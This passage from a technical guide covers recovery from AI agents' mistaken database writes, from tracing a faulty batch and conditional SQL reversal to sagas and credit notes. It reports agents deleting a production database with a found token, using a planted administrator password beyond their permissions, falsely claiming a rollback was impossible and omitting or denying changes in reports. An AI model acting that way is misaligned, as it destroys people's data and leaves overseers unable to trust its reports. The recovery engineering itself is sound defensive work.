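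Agents' own accounts of the damage have gaps too. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, gave small models risky tasks on nine kinds of database. When an agent did damage, it failed to produce a usable report at least a fifth of the time, usually because it had run out of turns. At least 4% of the reports agents did write omitted or denied the change. The largest model had 35 billion parameters, so these rates may not apply to leading models. An investigator should still start from the database's records rather than the agent's summary.

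### From the symptom to the write, and on to its effects

Suppose the first sign of trouble on Thursday is a single invoice with an odd due date. An investigator with the records described in the previous section could proceed like this:

1. The invoice took its due date from the customer's payment terms, which are 60 days.
2. The history of that field shows that the agent changed it from 30 on Monday.
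3. The undo record shows why the agent chose this customer: a "key account" label that is 14 months old.
4. The same label put all 200 customers in the batch. Comparing them with their contracts reveals 12 errors.
5. For each of the 12, the investigator looks for everything that has used the new terms since Monday.

Someone who stopped at the second step would fix the error for one customer and miss the other 11. Seven of those 11 have not yet received an invoice that could reveal the error. *CUADebug* (2026), which covers agents that operate a computer through its screen, likewise argues for tracing a failure back to the step that caused it instead of inspecting only the final state.

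Delay makes the original error harder to find. In the failures that Hu and colleagues collected, the median mistake became evident 17 steps later, and 60% of those that became evident during the run did so only at the final step. The agents could see only their last 20 screenshots. When the takeover point moved from 20 to 25 steps after the mistake, the original screenshot was no longer visible, and GPT 5.5 recognised more errors (21.0%, up from 16.2%) but completed fewer tasks (18.9%, down from 25.5%). Hu and colleagues suggest that the consequences had become easier to see while the cause had become harder to identify. Similarly, an investigator who has the odd invoice but no history of the payment terms can see the consequence but may struggle to identify the cause.

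The fifth step can easily turn up too much or too little. A list of everyone who opened the 12 records since Monday would include a salesperson who only needed a phone number. A list of items that the billing system created from the payment terms would be shorter, but might omit a cash forecast that someone prepared in a spreadsheet on Tuesday. That forecast is wrong even though it changed no customer data, and if the company delayed a purchase because of it, that decision needs review too. The investigator has to repeat the search for each affected item until it turns up nothing new.

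The company should limit the damage while the search continues. It can pause invoicing for the suspect customers and stop the agent from running similar batches. Zhang and colleagues' EffectMatch, which compares a result with what was approved, similarly halts dependent steps if a committed result doesn't match the approval. It also halts them if it can't establish what happened, for example because the reply to a payment request never arrived.

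### Who may trigger a reversal

A reversal is a new write, so it requires at least the same authority as any other change to payment terms. Pausing is less risky, so the company could let any employee pause invoicing or the agent but let only a few people reverse changes.

The agent could reverse a change fastest, but it may be wrong about what it has done. Vanlightly describes a user who asked Google's Gemini CLI agent to move files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent treated it as successful and tried to move the files one by one, which destroyed them. When the user asked the agent to undo the move, it looked for the files in the folder that had never been created. Vanlightly concludes that the failures that cause a mistake can also make the repair fail, and that recovery may need systems outside the agent.

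In the Replit case of July 2025, the agent wrongly told the user, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, that a rollback wouldn't work. The deleted database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the product had backups that users could restore with one click, NDTV reported. A Replit spokesperson told IT Brew that the agent had "hallucinated" and that the company had since made it search Replit's documentation before answering such questions.

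If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up on data that was still there. Kaya and colleagues describe two later incidents, at DataTalks.Club and PocketOS, in which an agent deleted a production database and the backups it could reach. Both companies recovered their data from copies held by their hosting providers. Anyone who needs to know whether data is recoverable should therefore ask whoever runs the backups.

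Taking recovery rights away from the agent works only if it can't get the same access another way. In the same database study, the researchers planted an administrator's password in an application table. Agents with limited permissions found and used it in 24 of 4,032 trials, mostly to make a change that their own account didn't allow.

The manager who approved the change knows what it was for and which customers matter, but may not know how to restore a database and may be reluctant to admit a mistake. A database operator can restore almost anything but can't tell whether a value such as 45 days was a concession somebody agreed to. According to its documentation, Replit now lets anyone who can edit a database restore it. This is simple, but it lets one person find an error, judge it and reverse it without anyone else checking.

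### A separate service for undoing changes

The company could also give the job to a separate program. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built one as part of a system that repairs faults in cloud computing without human help. One agent detects a fault, another diagnoses it, a third attempts a repair, and an undo agent reverses the repair if it makes things worse. STRATUS measures how bad the situation is with a weighted sum:

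severity = w₁ × active alerts + w₂ × broken service commitments + w₃ × unhealthy machines

A complete outage counts as infinitely severe. Each repair attempt then goes as follows:

1. The repair agent records the current state.
2. It runs up to 20 commands, while a lock prevents any other agent from making changes.
3. If the severity is no higher than before, the repair stays. Otherwise, the undo agent restores the recorded state.

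A repair can make things worse for a while. In one example, severity rises from 12 to 18 and then falls to 9, so the repair stays. In another, severity rises from 15 to 30, and the undo agent brings it back to 15. If the undo works and the severity score captures the harm, no attempt leaves the system worse than it found it, so a series of attempts can't either.

The undo agent in STRATUS mechanically reverses a list of recorded changes, starting with the latest, and makes no judgements of its own. STRATUS rejects commands that can't be undone or replaces them with recoverable ones, for example by moving a file to backup storage instead of deleting it.

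With the older model GPT-4o, STRATUS solved 9 of 13 repair problems. It solved 2 when the researchers allowed only one attempt per problem, and 3 when they allowed more attempts but no undoing in between, presumably because each failed attempt left the system harder to fix. Thirteen problems is a small sample, but the gap between 3 and 9 is large. STRATUS also solved half of the 18 problems in a second test suite. In eight of the 18, however, it relied on restarting the faulty components, which worked because the simulated faults didn't survive a restart, as real faults often do.

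STRATUS depends on two conditions that customer records don't meet. The company can't lock all other users out of 200 records from Monday to Thursday, so staff will edit some of them before the reversal. Wrong payment terms also don't set off an alert or break a server, so the severity score would not have changed on Monday and STRATUS would have kept the change.

A separate service could still help carry out a reversal that a person has decided on. In IT Brew, Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC recommends that agents leave critical tasks such as database updates to fixed scripts. A script can also write an "undo file" containing the original state or the exact inverse operation. In the example, anyone, including the agent, could report the 12 customers, someone responsible for payment terms could approve the repair, and a program with its own account could carry it out.

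It is debatable whether Monday's approval already covers the repair. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes that permission to act under some condition should include permission to compensate if the condition stops being true. If the manager approved 60 days for key accounts only, the service could then put other customers back on 30 days without asking. That would save time on the nine records that nobody has changed since. But the manager's consent should not extend to the customer on 45 days, because a colleague made that change after the approval and the manager may not know about it.

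### What the approver of a reversal should see

Like the original change, a reversal can affect the wrong customers, rely on old data or set off unwanted automations. The company's system emails every customer whose terms change, so putting the wrong customers back on 30-day terms would send each of them a second automatic email, perhaps with no explanation.

A useful request for approval on Thursday might contain the following:

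| Item | In the example |
|---|---|
| Records to change now | Nine customers, from 60 days to 30 |
| Evidence for each | The contract's terms beside the saved old value |
| Later edits at risk | Two new addresses; one change to 45 days |
| Records to leave alone | The 188 customers who belong in the batch |
| What the reversal will trigger | Nine automatic emails, unless someone switches them off |
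| What will remain | Monday's emails to all 12; five invoices with late due dates |
| Way back | The current values, saved before the reversal |
| Decide by | The next invoice run |

People easily forget that a reversal may also need to be undone, because they think of reversing as the safe step. According to Replit's documentation, restoring a live database to an earlier moment replaces the current data, and users can then restore to an even earlier moment but not a later one. Someone who enters the wrong date could lose several days of good data.

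A preview reduces this risk. According to Neon, which provides databases for Replit, when a user asks to see an earlier version of an app, Neon creates a temporary branch of the database as it was at the time of that version. The preview runs on the branch without affecting the live data. The company could use such a branch to compare the 12 customers' old and current records before anyone changes them.

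The approver should also see what the reversal won't undo. Kaya and colleagues tested the standard backup methods of four databases with scripted mistakes, and restoring the backup recovered all the protected data. But in one scenario the mistake had created a new administrator account, and that account was still there on two of the databases after the restore.

### When software should reverse a change by itself

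Each item in such a request takes time to prepare, so automatic reversal makes most sense for errors that do more harm with each minute. A cloud outage can affect many users within a few minutes, and STRATUS can try a repair, undo it and try another before an engineer has read the first alert.

The argument against it starts with false alarms. Suppose an alert is right with probability p. If it is right, the error costs h per hour, and a person would take t hours to respond. If it is wrong, an automatic reversal undoes a correct change at a cost of c. Assuming the person would make the right decision, automatic reversal pays off on average when

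p × h × t > (1 − p) × c

With the alert described earlier, p is one third, so the software should reverse the change without waiting for a person only if the harm during the wait would be more than twice the cost of a mistaken reversal. Suppose a person takes four hours to respond and a mistaken reversal costs $200. If the error costs $50 an hour, the expected saving from acting immediately is about $67 and the expected cost is about $133, so it is better to wait. At $500 an hour, the expected saving is about $667, so the software should act.

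Waiting to reverse the payment terms does little harm until the next invoice run, while a mistaken reversal would lead a good customer to think the company had withdrawn its offer. Pausing invoices for the flagged customers avoids most of the harm from wrong terms, and does much less damage than a reversal if the alert is false. Similarly, if a supplier's bank details look wrong, the software can hold that evening's payment and leave the details for a person to check.

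Automatic reversal can also create a loop. If the agent's task runs every day and the "key account" labels are still out of date, the agent will set the 12 customers to 60 days again each morning and the undo service will set them back, with an email to the customers each time. The company can prevent this by suspending the agent's task at the first reversal and allowing only one automatic reversal per record before a person has to look at it.

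## Restoring data without erasing later work

After an authorized person approves the reversal, a program has to restore the old payment terms. The undo records contain the right values, but the company has kept working since Monday, and a careless restoration would erase some of that work along with the error.

### Returning everything to an earlier moment

The least selective method is point-in-time recovery. It uses a full backup, or snapshot, and the transaction log to return the whole database to a chosen time, such as Monday at 10:41, a minute before the agent's write. According to Database Trends' *Minimize Outages With Transaction Recovery*, this removes every later transaction, and staff must then rerun or re-enter the valid ones.

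If the company restored Monday's data on Thursday, it would lose the 188 correct changes, the three staff edits, and any new customers and incoming payments recorded since Monday. The five invoices with late due dates would also disappear from the accounts, although five customers would still have them.

A full rollback discards more valid work with each day the error goes unnoticed. If the company records 2,000 changes a day, going back three days to correct 12 values means re-entering almost 6,000 other changes. *Trusted Recovery from Information Attacks* (Jajodia, Ammann and Liu, 2001) makes the same point about databases that an intruder has tampered with.

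Some tools can restore a smaller part of the data. Salesforce's *How to Keep Your Business Resilient with Backup and Restore* describes a feature that compares a backup with the current data and restores selected records. The company could restore the 12 customers and leave the 188 alone. But if the tool replaces entire records, two customers' addresses will revert to the old ones, and the 45 days that a colleague entered for a third customer will be lost.

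### What "rewind" products offer

Several backup companies sell recovery products with "rewind" in the name, but the products do different things. Commvault's *Cloud Rewind Overview* describes a service that returns all or chosen parts of a cloud system to an earlier point in time. Rubrik claims more precise recovery for Agent Rewind, which it launched in August 2025 specifically for agents' mistakes.

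Rubrik's *When AI Agents Go Awry* (2025) gives the example of an agent that updates a sales deal and accidentally cuts the link between the deal and the customer's account. The error triggers no alarm, and staff have to clean up the data when it is discovered later. With Agent Rewind, a user would find the agent's action in a list, open it and rewind to "a safe and recent recovery point".

That phrase could describe an ordinary snapshot restore, but in a product brief published the same month, Rubrik promises to undo the agent's changes without affecting others or restoring the full system. To find the agent's changes, Rubrik records its inputs, memory and tool calls, and links each change to the prompt that led to it. In a brief from March 2026, Rubrik calls the feature "selective rollback" and promises no downtime or data loss, but notes that not all features of the wider product are available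 yet.

Rubrik's head of AI, Devvret Rishi, told IT Brew that the snapshots cover systems the company's product already monitors. He said bank transfers and actions outside the customer's control are harder to undo.

None of Rubrik's documents includes test results or explains what happens if a person edits a record after the agent has changed it. For the customer now on 45 days, it is unclear what undoing only the agent's change would mean, because the agent's value has already been replaced. A company considering such a product can let an agent change a field in a test system, edit another field in the same record and then the agent's field by hand, and check what the rewind does after each edit.

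It should also test how old the restored values are. Suppose the last snapshot is from Sunday night, a colleague corrects a customer's terms from 14 days to 30 on Monday morning, and the agent then writes to the same record. Restoring from that snapshot alone would bring back the 14-day terms. Saving the old value in the same transaction as the agent's write avoids this.

### The PocketOS deletion

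A full restore is still the right method when the whole database is gone, if a copy exists elsewhere. On 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The agent was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when its login details didn't work. It found an access token on the user's machine and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the database.

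Nobody had approved this deletion. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, quotes PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, as writing that the agent acted "entirely on its own initiative" and that there was no confirmation step. Railway's Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees that nobody had told the agent to delete a database. The token gave access to everything in the account, far more than the task needed. Railway's dashboard delayed deletions by 48 hours, but the older interface that the agent called carried them out immediately.

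Techzine reported that PocketOS kept its backups on the same volume as its data, so the deletion removed both. Backups stored this way help if someone damages a table, but not if someone deletes the volume. The newest copy that PocketOS could still reach was months old.

Reports differ on how much data PocketOS got back. Techzine wrote that PocketOS could not fully recover the data from the past few months, but Abdelwahab wrote that Railway had recovered the database and that the customer was "back up with all their data". Crane confirmed the recovery in a 27 April post, which Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces. Techzine's account probably describes the situation before the recovery, since both companies say that Railway recovered the data and Railway says it recovered all of it.

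Railway stores "disaster backups" separately from its customers' volumes, even for customers who haven't set up their own backups. Abdelwahab doesn't specify which copy Railway used. He writes that the deletion made PocketOS's own backups look unavailable, so some of them may have survived. Either way, PocketOS could not have restored the data without Railway's help.

Crane and Railway's chief executive both said the restore took 30 minutes once they were in contact, but Crane described about 30 hours of disruption. During that time, some rental companies couldn't find the bookings of people who had come to collect a car. A company that relies on its host's backups should find out in advance whom to call and how quickly they can act.

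Railway now delays deletions through the older interface by 48 hours too, and has delayed the deletion of backups. Two days is long enough for a missing database, which people notice at once, but would be too short for the payment terms, which nobody questioned until Thursday.

### Reversing the agent's own calls

A restore could not overwrite any data on the PocketOS volume because none was left. The company with the 12 wrong payment terms has a database full of correct data that a restore could overwrite, so it needs to reverse only particular changes. In *PLANARIAN*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system that prepares for such reversals each time an agent makes a call.

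Planarian puts a proxy, a program that passes on requests, between the agent and the MCP server for the database. When the agent sends a statement that changes data, the proxy does the following:

1. It checks whether it can make the statement reversible. If not, it rejects the call before it runs.
2. It opens a transaction and saves the old values of the rows that the statement will change.
3. It runs the agent's original statement.
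4. It records the keys, or identifiers, of the affected rows and commits everything together.
5. It adds the reverse action to an undo log. For changed or deleted rows, this means writing back the saved values. For new rows, it means deleting the rows with the recorded keys.

To undo several calls, Planarian works through the log from the latest to the earliest. Suppose an agent changes a customer's terms from 30 days to 60 and then from 60 to 90. The saved old values are 30 and 60. Working backwards, Planarian writes 60 and then 30, which restores the original terms. If it worked in the original order, it would write 30 and then 60, and the customer would end up with 60 days instead of 30.

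Planarian also saves the agent's files and running programs and restores them together with the database. If it restored only the database, an agent that had cleaned up customer records and written a report on the cleanup might still have the report after the changes were undone.

This protection adds little time. Guo and colleagues recorded agents' tool calls and replayed them with and without Planarian. It added 1% to the total time for nine system-administration tasks and less than 3% for 16 software-building tasks. A simpler method that copied everything each time added 20% and 59%, respectively. These tasks involved only local files and programs. In another 50 tasks, which used a PostgreSQL database, Planarian saved the state after every request and rolled everything back at the end. The overhead was 3%. Each database call took about 1.3 times as long, but the calls make up a small part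 of an agent's working time.

These tests measured speed, and nobody else was changing the data. Planarian guarantees a consistent result only if no other user affects the data that the agent can read or change. An agent meets this condition when it works in its own test database, but not when it shares customer records with a sales team.

Using Planarian's rollback on Thursday would cause three problems. A single statement changed all 200 customers, so reversing it would also undo the 188 correct changes. Planarian returns to a saved point by reversing every call since then, which would include any good work the agent had done on Tuesday and Wednesday. It would also write back Monday's values even where staff had since entered new ones. The saved rows would still be useful, but the company would need a more selective way to restore them.

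### What later edits do to a restoration

Waghmare and Sufi tested how different ways of restoring data deal with later edits. In the first set of tests, an agent edited a text file, and the researchers then tried to undo the edit in three ways:

- The snapshot method puts the whole old file back.
- The guard puts the old file back only if nobody has changed the file since the agent's edit. Otherwise, it leaves the file alone and refers the case to a person.
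- The three-way merge compares the file before the agent's edit, the file just after it and the current file. It removes the agent's edit and keeps later ones, unless they overlap.

The researchers tried each method in four situations, with four versions of the text, which makes 48 observations.

| Situation | Snapshot | Guard | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No later edit | Restores the file | Restores the file | Restores the file |
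| Later edit in another paragraph | Erases the later edit | Leaves the file for a person | Removes the agent's edit, keeps the later one |
| Later edit on the same line | Erases the later edit | Leaves the file for a person | Leaves the file for a person |
| No saved copy of the old text | Agent's edit doesn't run | Agent's edit doesn't run | Agent's edit doesn't run |

All four versions of the text gave the same results, but they differed only in their characters and line endings, so they add little to the evidence. The tests show that restoring a snapshot can erase a colleague's edit even when the edit is unrelated to the mistake, though they can't show how often each situation occurs at work. The two customers with new addresses resemble the second row of the table, and the customer with 45 days resembles the third.

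A second set of tests used real tools for SQLite and Git. In one, an agent created a database table and somebody then added a row to it. Deleting the table, the obvious way to undo its creation, also deleted the new row. The database then matched its original state exactly, so comparing it with a copy from before the agent's write would not have revealed the loss. A guard that checked for later changes blocked the deletion, and the row survived.

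Another SQLite test had the opposite result. An agent changed one row, someone then edited a different row, and the researchers restored the value the agent had replaced. The database correctly differed from its original state because it still contained the later edit. A restoration test therefore has to check both that the mistake is gone and that later work is still there.

In a Git test, an agent committed a change to a shared project and a contributor then committed another. When the researchers ran a command that goes back one commit, it removed the contributor's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place, though the contributor's file was still on disk. A button that undoes the last change to a customer's record could do similar damage. For the customer on 45 days, it would delete the colleague's edit and restore the agent's 60. The company has to select the change to reverse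 by its identifier, not its position in the history. A guard in the Git test checked whether the agent's commit was still the latest and left the repair to a person.

An action that looks like an exact inverse can fail to restore the earlier state. Git users can select part of a file's changes for their next commit. After a tool cleared such a selection in one test, the researchers added the file again, which selected all of its changes, including those the user had left out. Only a saved copy of the original selection could have restored it.

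In all these tests, the later edit was complete before the restoration began. The results don't show what happens if a colleague saves a change while the restoration is running, so the check for later edits should be part of the write itself.

### A conditional update for the 12 customers

A database can do the check and the write in one statement. This one, in PostgreSQL's version of SQL, reverses the agent's change only where the agent's value is still in place:

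```sql
UPDATE customers AS c
SET    terms = u.old_terms
FROM   undo_records AS u
JOIN   approved_repairs AS a ON a.customer_id = u.customer_id
WHERE  u.run_id = 512
  AND  c.id = u.customer_id
  AND  c.terms = u.new_terms
RETURNING c.id;
```

The table `approved_repairs` lists the 12 customers whose terms someone has agreed to correct, so the statement cannot change the other 188. The table `undo_records` holds the old and new terms from the agent's run on Monday, number 512, which changed them from 30 days to 60. The condition `c.terms = u.new_terms` guards against overwriting later changes by requiring that the customer's terms are still the 60 days the agent wrote. The last line returns the customer number for each record the statement changed.

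Nobody has touched the records of nine customers, so their terms are still 60 days and the statement sets them to 30. It does the same for the two customers with new addresses, and leaves those addresses unchanged because it writes only to the terms field. The last customer's terms are 45 days, not 60, so the statement skips that record. It returns 11 customer numbers, which a program can compare with the list of 12 to find the missing one and send it to a person.

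Waghmare and Sufi used this kind of update to restore the old values in their SQLite tests. When somebody had since edited the same row, the update changed nothing, so the later value remained.

The methods would have these effects in the example:

| Method | Customers returned to 30 days | Staff edits to the 12 records lost | Records left for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the whole database | 200 | 3 | 0 |
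| Restore the 12 complete records | 12 | 3 | 0 |
| Restore a record only if its version number is unchanged | 9 | 0 | 3 |
| Restore the terms only if they are still 60 | 11 | 0 | 1 |

The version check also gives a person the two address changes to review, which takes little effort with three records but could take days with 3,000. Checking only the terms saves that effort but has two weaknesses.

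The first problem is that a value can change and change back. Suppose a colleague noticed the 60 days on Tuesday and set the terms to 30, and on Wednesday the sales director agreed to 60 days for this customer after all. The 60 in the record is now correct, but the statement would overwrite it because it matches the agent's value. The field's history shows both edits, so the company can avoid this by restoring the old terms only if nobody has changed them since the agent's write. If the sales director changed nothing because the record already showed 60 days, no check on the data will reveal the decision, and somebody has to ask the people who deal with these customers.

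The other weakness is that two fields may depend on each other. An address may have changed because another company bought the customer, and the buyer's contract may include different terms. A merge that keeps the new address but restores the old terms would create a combination nobody agreed to. Programmers have the same problem when two edits to different parts of a program merge without a conflict but don't work together. For fields known to be related, such as payment terms and a credit limit, the statement can check both before it changes either.

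The transaction should also save the current values, just as the agent's write should. The approval has to match the statement, since a manager who agreed to correct the nine untouched records hasn't agreed to correct 11.

With rented software, the supplier's interface may require the complete record rather than a single field. If a program sends back the copy it saved on Monday with only the terms corrected, it will overwrite the new address, just as restoring a snapshot would. The program has to read the current record first and, if the interface allows it, check the version number when it writes.

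That leaves the customer on 45 days, which may not be a negotiated concession. The colleague may have noticed that 60 was wrong and guessed at the right number. Or the customer may have asked for more time, and the colleague, seeing 60 days on the screen, may have thought 45 was a reduction. In that case, the colleague made a legitimate decision based on a wrong value and might have decided differently if the record had shown 30.

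### When later work used the wrong value

Restoring an old value is harder if someone has already calculated something else from the wrong one. Korth and colleagues describe this problem for transactions that are still open. If one transaction has read a value that another wrote, undoing the writer means also undoing the reader, then any transaction that read the reader's results, and so on. They call this a cascading abort. Once these transactions have committed, the database can no longer abort them, so someone has to find and repair the chain of dependent changes.

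Suppose one of the 12 customers has the following history:

| When | Transaction | What it read | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | The agent sets the terms to 60 days | The customer's group | Wrong |
| Tuesday | The billing system creates an invoice due in 60 days | The payment terms | Affected |
| Tuesday night | A program adds up the money due next month | The invoice's due date | Affected indirectly |
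| Wednesday | A colleague corrects the address | The old address | Unaffected |

The conditional update would correct the terms but leave the invoice's due date and the monthly total wrong. A full restore would correct all three but lose the address.

Jajodia and colleagues developed methods that repair only the damaged part. They had attackers in mind, but a method that starts from a list of bad transactions works just as well if the culprit is an agent that made a mistake. One family of methods follows what each transaction read:

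1. Mark every value that the bad transactions wrote as damaged.
2. Go through the later transactions in order. If one of them read a damaged value, mark that transaction as affected and the values it wrote as damaged.
3. If an unaffected transaction has since overwritten a damaged value, mark the value as clean.
4. Undo the bad and affected transactions, from the latest to the earliest, and leave all others alone.
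5. Run the legitimate transactions among the affected ones again, now with correct data.

In the example, this would remove the monthly total and the invoice, restore the 30 days, and then recreate the invoice and the total. The new address would remain because the colleague's transaction never read the payment terms. This requires the database to record which fields each transaction reads. If it recorded only that the colleague had opened the customer's record, the method would also mark the address correction as affected.

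The bigger obstacle is that databases normally record what each transaction wrote but not what it read. Jajodia and colleagues wrote that the systems of 2001 could not distinguish transactions that had read corrupted values from those that hadn't. They proposed two ways to get this information. The database can log every read, which takes up space and time, or programmers can analyse each type of transaction in advance and write down what it reads. For example, the program that creates invoices always reads the payment terms of the customer it bills. Using that description and the usual log of writes, software can later work out which invoices used the wrong terms.

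Most companies could keep a simple list of the programs and reports that use each important field, but the list won't cover the people who use it. The database may record that a colleague opened a record showing 60 days on Tuesday and entered 45 days on Wednesday, but it can't record whether seeing the 60 influenced the decision.

### Keeping more of the affected work

Undoing every transaction that read a damaged value can be wasteful, because the wrong value doesn't always affect the change a transaction makes. Suppose a customer owes $1,000, an agent wrongly adds a charge of $500, and the customer then pays $200. The payment transaction read the wrong balance, $1,500, and wrote $1,300. Restoring the old balance of $1,000 would lose the payment. Undoing both transactions and running the payment again would give the right answer, $800. Subtracting $500 from the current balance would also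 give $800 without touching the payment, because additions and subtractions give the same total in any order.

That shortcut fails if the later transaction multiplies the balance. If the system had added a 2% late fee instead of recording a payment, the balance would be $1,500 × 1.02 = $1,530. Subtracting $500 leaves $1,030, but the customer should owe $1,000 × 1.02 = $1,020. The extra $10 is the fee on the mistaken $500, so the company has to recalculate the fee.

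In *Rewriting histories* (2000), the same three researchers used this difference to save more legitimate transactions than following reads alone. Their algorithm reorders the history so that unaffected transactions come first and the bad and affected ones come last. It then looks for transactions in the last part that it can also keep, such as the $200 payment. Someone has to establish beforehand which types of transaction can be reordered without changing the result.

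Mullins, a writer on database administration, also describes an older method called REDO recovery. Software collects the good transactions as SQL statements. The administrator then returns the database to a point before the mistake and runs those statements. This is faster than re-entering three days of work by hand, and it would preserve the address and the other staff edits. But if a statement contains an already calculated value, such as a due date 60 days away, running it again brings the error back. Mullins gives a similar warning about undoing only the bad transaction, because someone must then check later changes that may have relied on its data.

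The amount of repair work depends on how quickly the damage spreads. If each wrong record leads to an average of r new ones a day, 12 wrong records become 12 × (1 + r)^t after t days. With r at 0.1, that's 16 records after three days and 209 after 30. Real growth is less regular, since one monthly report may use thousands of records, while most customer records feed into little else. Even so, pausing invoicing early also keeps the repair small.

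Repairing data rarely requires stopping the whole system. Jajodia and colleagues distinguish between repairs that halt the system, repairs that let people keep working with some restrictions, and repairs that users don't notice. Luenam and Liu built a tool that traces and repairs damage in a commercial database while normal work continues. New transactions can read a damaged value before the tool reaches it, and so spread the damage to data it has already checked. The tool therefore has to keep checking new transactions as well as old ones, and it needs a reliable test for when the repair is complete.

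The company does not need such a tool for 12 customers. If it pauses their invoicing, staff can keep using the records while someone restores the payment terms and recalculates whatever used them. This can correct the due dates and the monthly total in the company's own systems, but the five customers will still have invoices that give them 60 days to pay.

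## Compensating for effects that cannot be erased

To correct the five invoices, the company has to cancel each one with a credit note and issue a new one. It also has to write to all 12 customers to correct the email they have read. Database researchers worked out rules for compensating actions like these in the 1980s, though for a different problem.

### Sagas

In *Sagas*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of short ones, called a saga, so that it would not hold up other users' shorter transactions. Each transaction in the saga commits on its own, and other users' transactions can run in between. The database guarantees that either the whole saga completes or compensating transactions make up for the steps already committed.

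Each step, T1 to Tn, has a compensating action, C1 to Cn. If T4 fails and leaves no effect, the full sequence is T1, T2, T3, C3, C2, C1. The compensations run in reverse because a later step may depend on an earlier one.

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies compensation to an agent system that books a trip. The five steps are booking a flight to Berlin, a hotel there, a train to Cologne, a hotel in Cologne and a flight home. If the Cologne hotel is full, the system cancels the train, the Berlin hotel and the flight to Berlin, in that order.

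A single database transaction would have hidden the first three bookings from everyone else until all five had gone through. In a saga, other people see each booking as soon as it goes through and can act on it. A traveller who finds the Berlin hotel full may book elsewhere, and cancelling the room later doesn't bring that traveller back. Cancelling a flight can also incur a fee in Chang and Geng's design, although they describe compensation as a return to the original state.

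### What happens to work that relied on the mistake

According to Korth and colleagues, the aim of compensation is to undo a transaction without undoing the later transactions that used its results. They call the compensation sound if the database ends up in a state it could have reached had only those later transactions run. If no other transaction has read those results, an ordinary undo achieves this.

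If other transactions have read the changed value, compensation is sound when each of its operations can run before or after each of theirs with the same result. Additions and subtractions meet this condition, as with the $200 payment and the mistaken $500 charge. But a transaction may also use the wrong value to decide what to do. Korth and colleagues give the example of a flight with 100 seats. Someone reserves five, the airline then turns down a request for three because too few seats are left, and the first customer cancels. The cancellation frees the five seats but does not undo the refusal.

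| Point in time | Seats reserved | Requests rejected so far |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 95 | 10 |
| After the reservation of five | 100 | 10 |
| After the request for three | 100 | 11 |
| After the cancellation | 95 | 11 |
| Had nobody reserved the five | 98 | 10 |

The cancellation is not sound, because the flight has three fewer passengers than it would have had otherwise. Korth and colleagues still find the outcome acceptable, because the seats are free again and the airline did reject a request. They therefore also define weaker standards that allow the final state to differ as long as chosen rules still hold, such as never reserving more seats than the plane has.

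Suppose the company gives at most 200 customers 60 days to pay, and on Tuesday it turned down another customer because the list was full. Correcting the 12 records frees 12 places, but the rejected customer won't hear about it unless someone goes through the week's refusals.

### When every step succeeded

In *ACTA*, a formal account of sagas (Chrysanthis and Ramamritham, 1992), the compensating transactions run if a saga aborts after some of its steps have committed. They don't run for a saga that completed successfully on Monday, even if someone finds out on Thursday that it did the wrong thing.

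Current software has the same limit. Restate makes software that lets programs continue after a crash, and its *Rollback on Failures* explains how to add compensation to an agent that uses it. Each booking tool adds a cancellation to a list just before it makes the booking. If a later step fails permanently, for instance because the right type of car isn't available, the program runs the cancellations from last to first. If the agent finishes normally, the program returns its answer and never uses the list.

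*How we built saga rollbacks for Cloudflare Workflows* (Kavitha, Malden and Venceslau) describes a similar feature from the internet company Cloudflare. Developers write each compensation next to the step it belongs to, and the software runs it only if the whole workflow fails. The software also compensates the failed step, because a payment company may have charged a card even though its reply never arrived.

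To compensate on Thursday for something the agent did on Monday, the company must have stored the compensating action somewhere that persists after Monday's run ends. For an invoice, the undo record could contain the compensating action (issue a credit note), the invoice number and any deadline. Some compensations expire before anyone needs them. For example, a supplier may accept a cancellation only until the goods ship.

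An agent's permission can also expire before its effects are reversed. *Always-On Agents* found no work that evaluates reversing the outside effects of an agent's tools after its permission has expired. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a system for running agents with controlled permissions, in which a compensation would need its own authorisation, like any other new write.

A compensation prepared on Monday may also be wrong by Thursday. If a customer has already paid one of the five invoices, its due date no longer matters, and a credit note for the full amount would leave the company owing that customer money. If a colleague noticed the odd date on Wednesday and cancelled the invoice with a credit note, a second one would also leave the company owing money. The software must therefore look up the invoice's current state before it acts.

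Compensation is harder when several agents work on the same data. Tallam points out that if their actions interleave, compensating for one agent's work may require coordinating with the others. For example, a second agent that has read the old due date could send a payment reminder that arrives after the company has cancelled the invoice.

### Correcting without deleting

Bookkeepers don't alter existing entries, and they choose a correction according to whether the mistake has reached the customer and whether the customer has overpaid. If the mistake exists only in the company's books, they add a reversing entry, which records the same amounts with the opposite sign. If the customer has the invoice, the company sends a credit note. If the customer has paid too much, the company also owes a refund.

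Suppose one of the five invoices is for $4,000 and the company corrects it on Friday:

| Date | Document | Amount | Time to pay | Customer owes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | Invoice 801 | $4,000 | 60 days | $4,000 |
| Friday | Credit note for invoice 801 | −$4,000 | None | $0 |
| Friday | Invoice 839, replacing 801 | $4,000 | 30 days | $4,000 |

After a correcting entry, the customer owes the same amount as before the agent's change, and anyone who looks at the account later can see what happened. This method also works after the accountants have closed the month, because they can date the correction in the current month.

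The credit note has to name the invoice it cancels. Otherwise the customer might pay both invoices, or deduct the credit from the new one and pay nothing. The company also has to decide when the new 30-day payment period starts. Counting from Friday gives the customer a few extra days, which seems fair because the mistake was the company's.

The email has no equivalent of a credit note, so the company can only send a second message that explains the mistake and gives the correct terms. For the customer on 45 days, someone must find out where that number came from before writing to them. If the company has switched off automatic emails during the repair, each customer gets only one message about the mistake.

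### Compensations that a model writes

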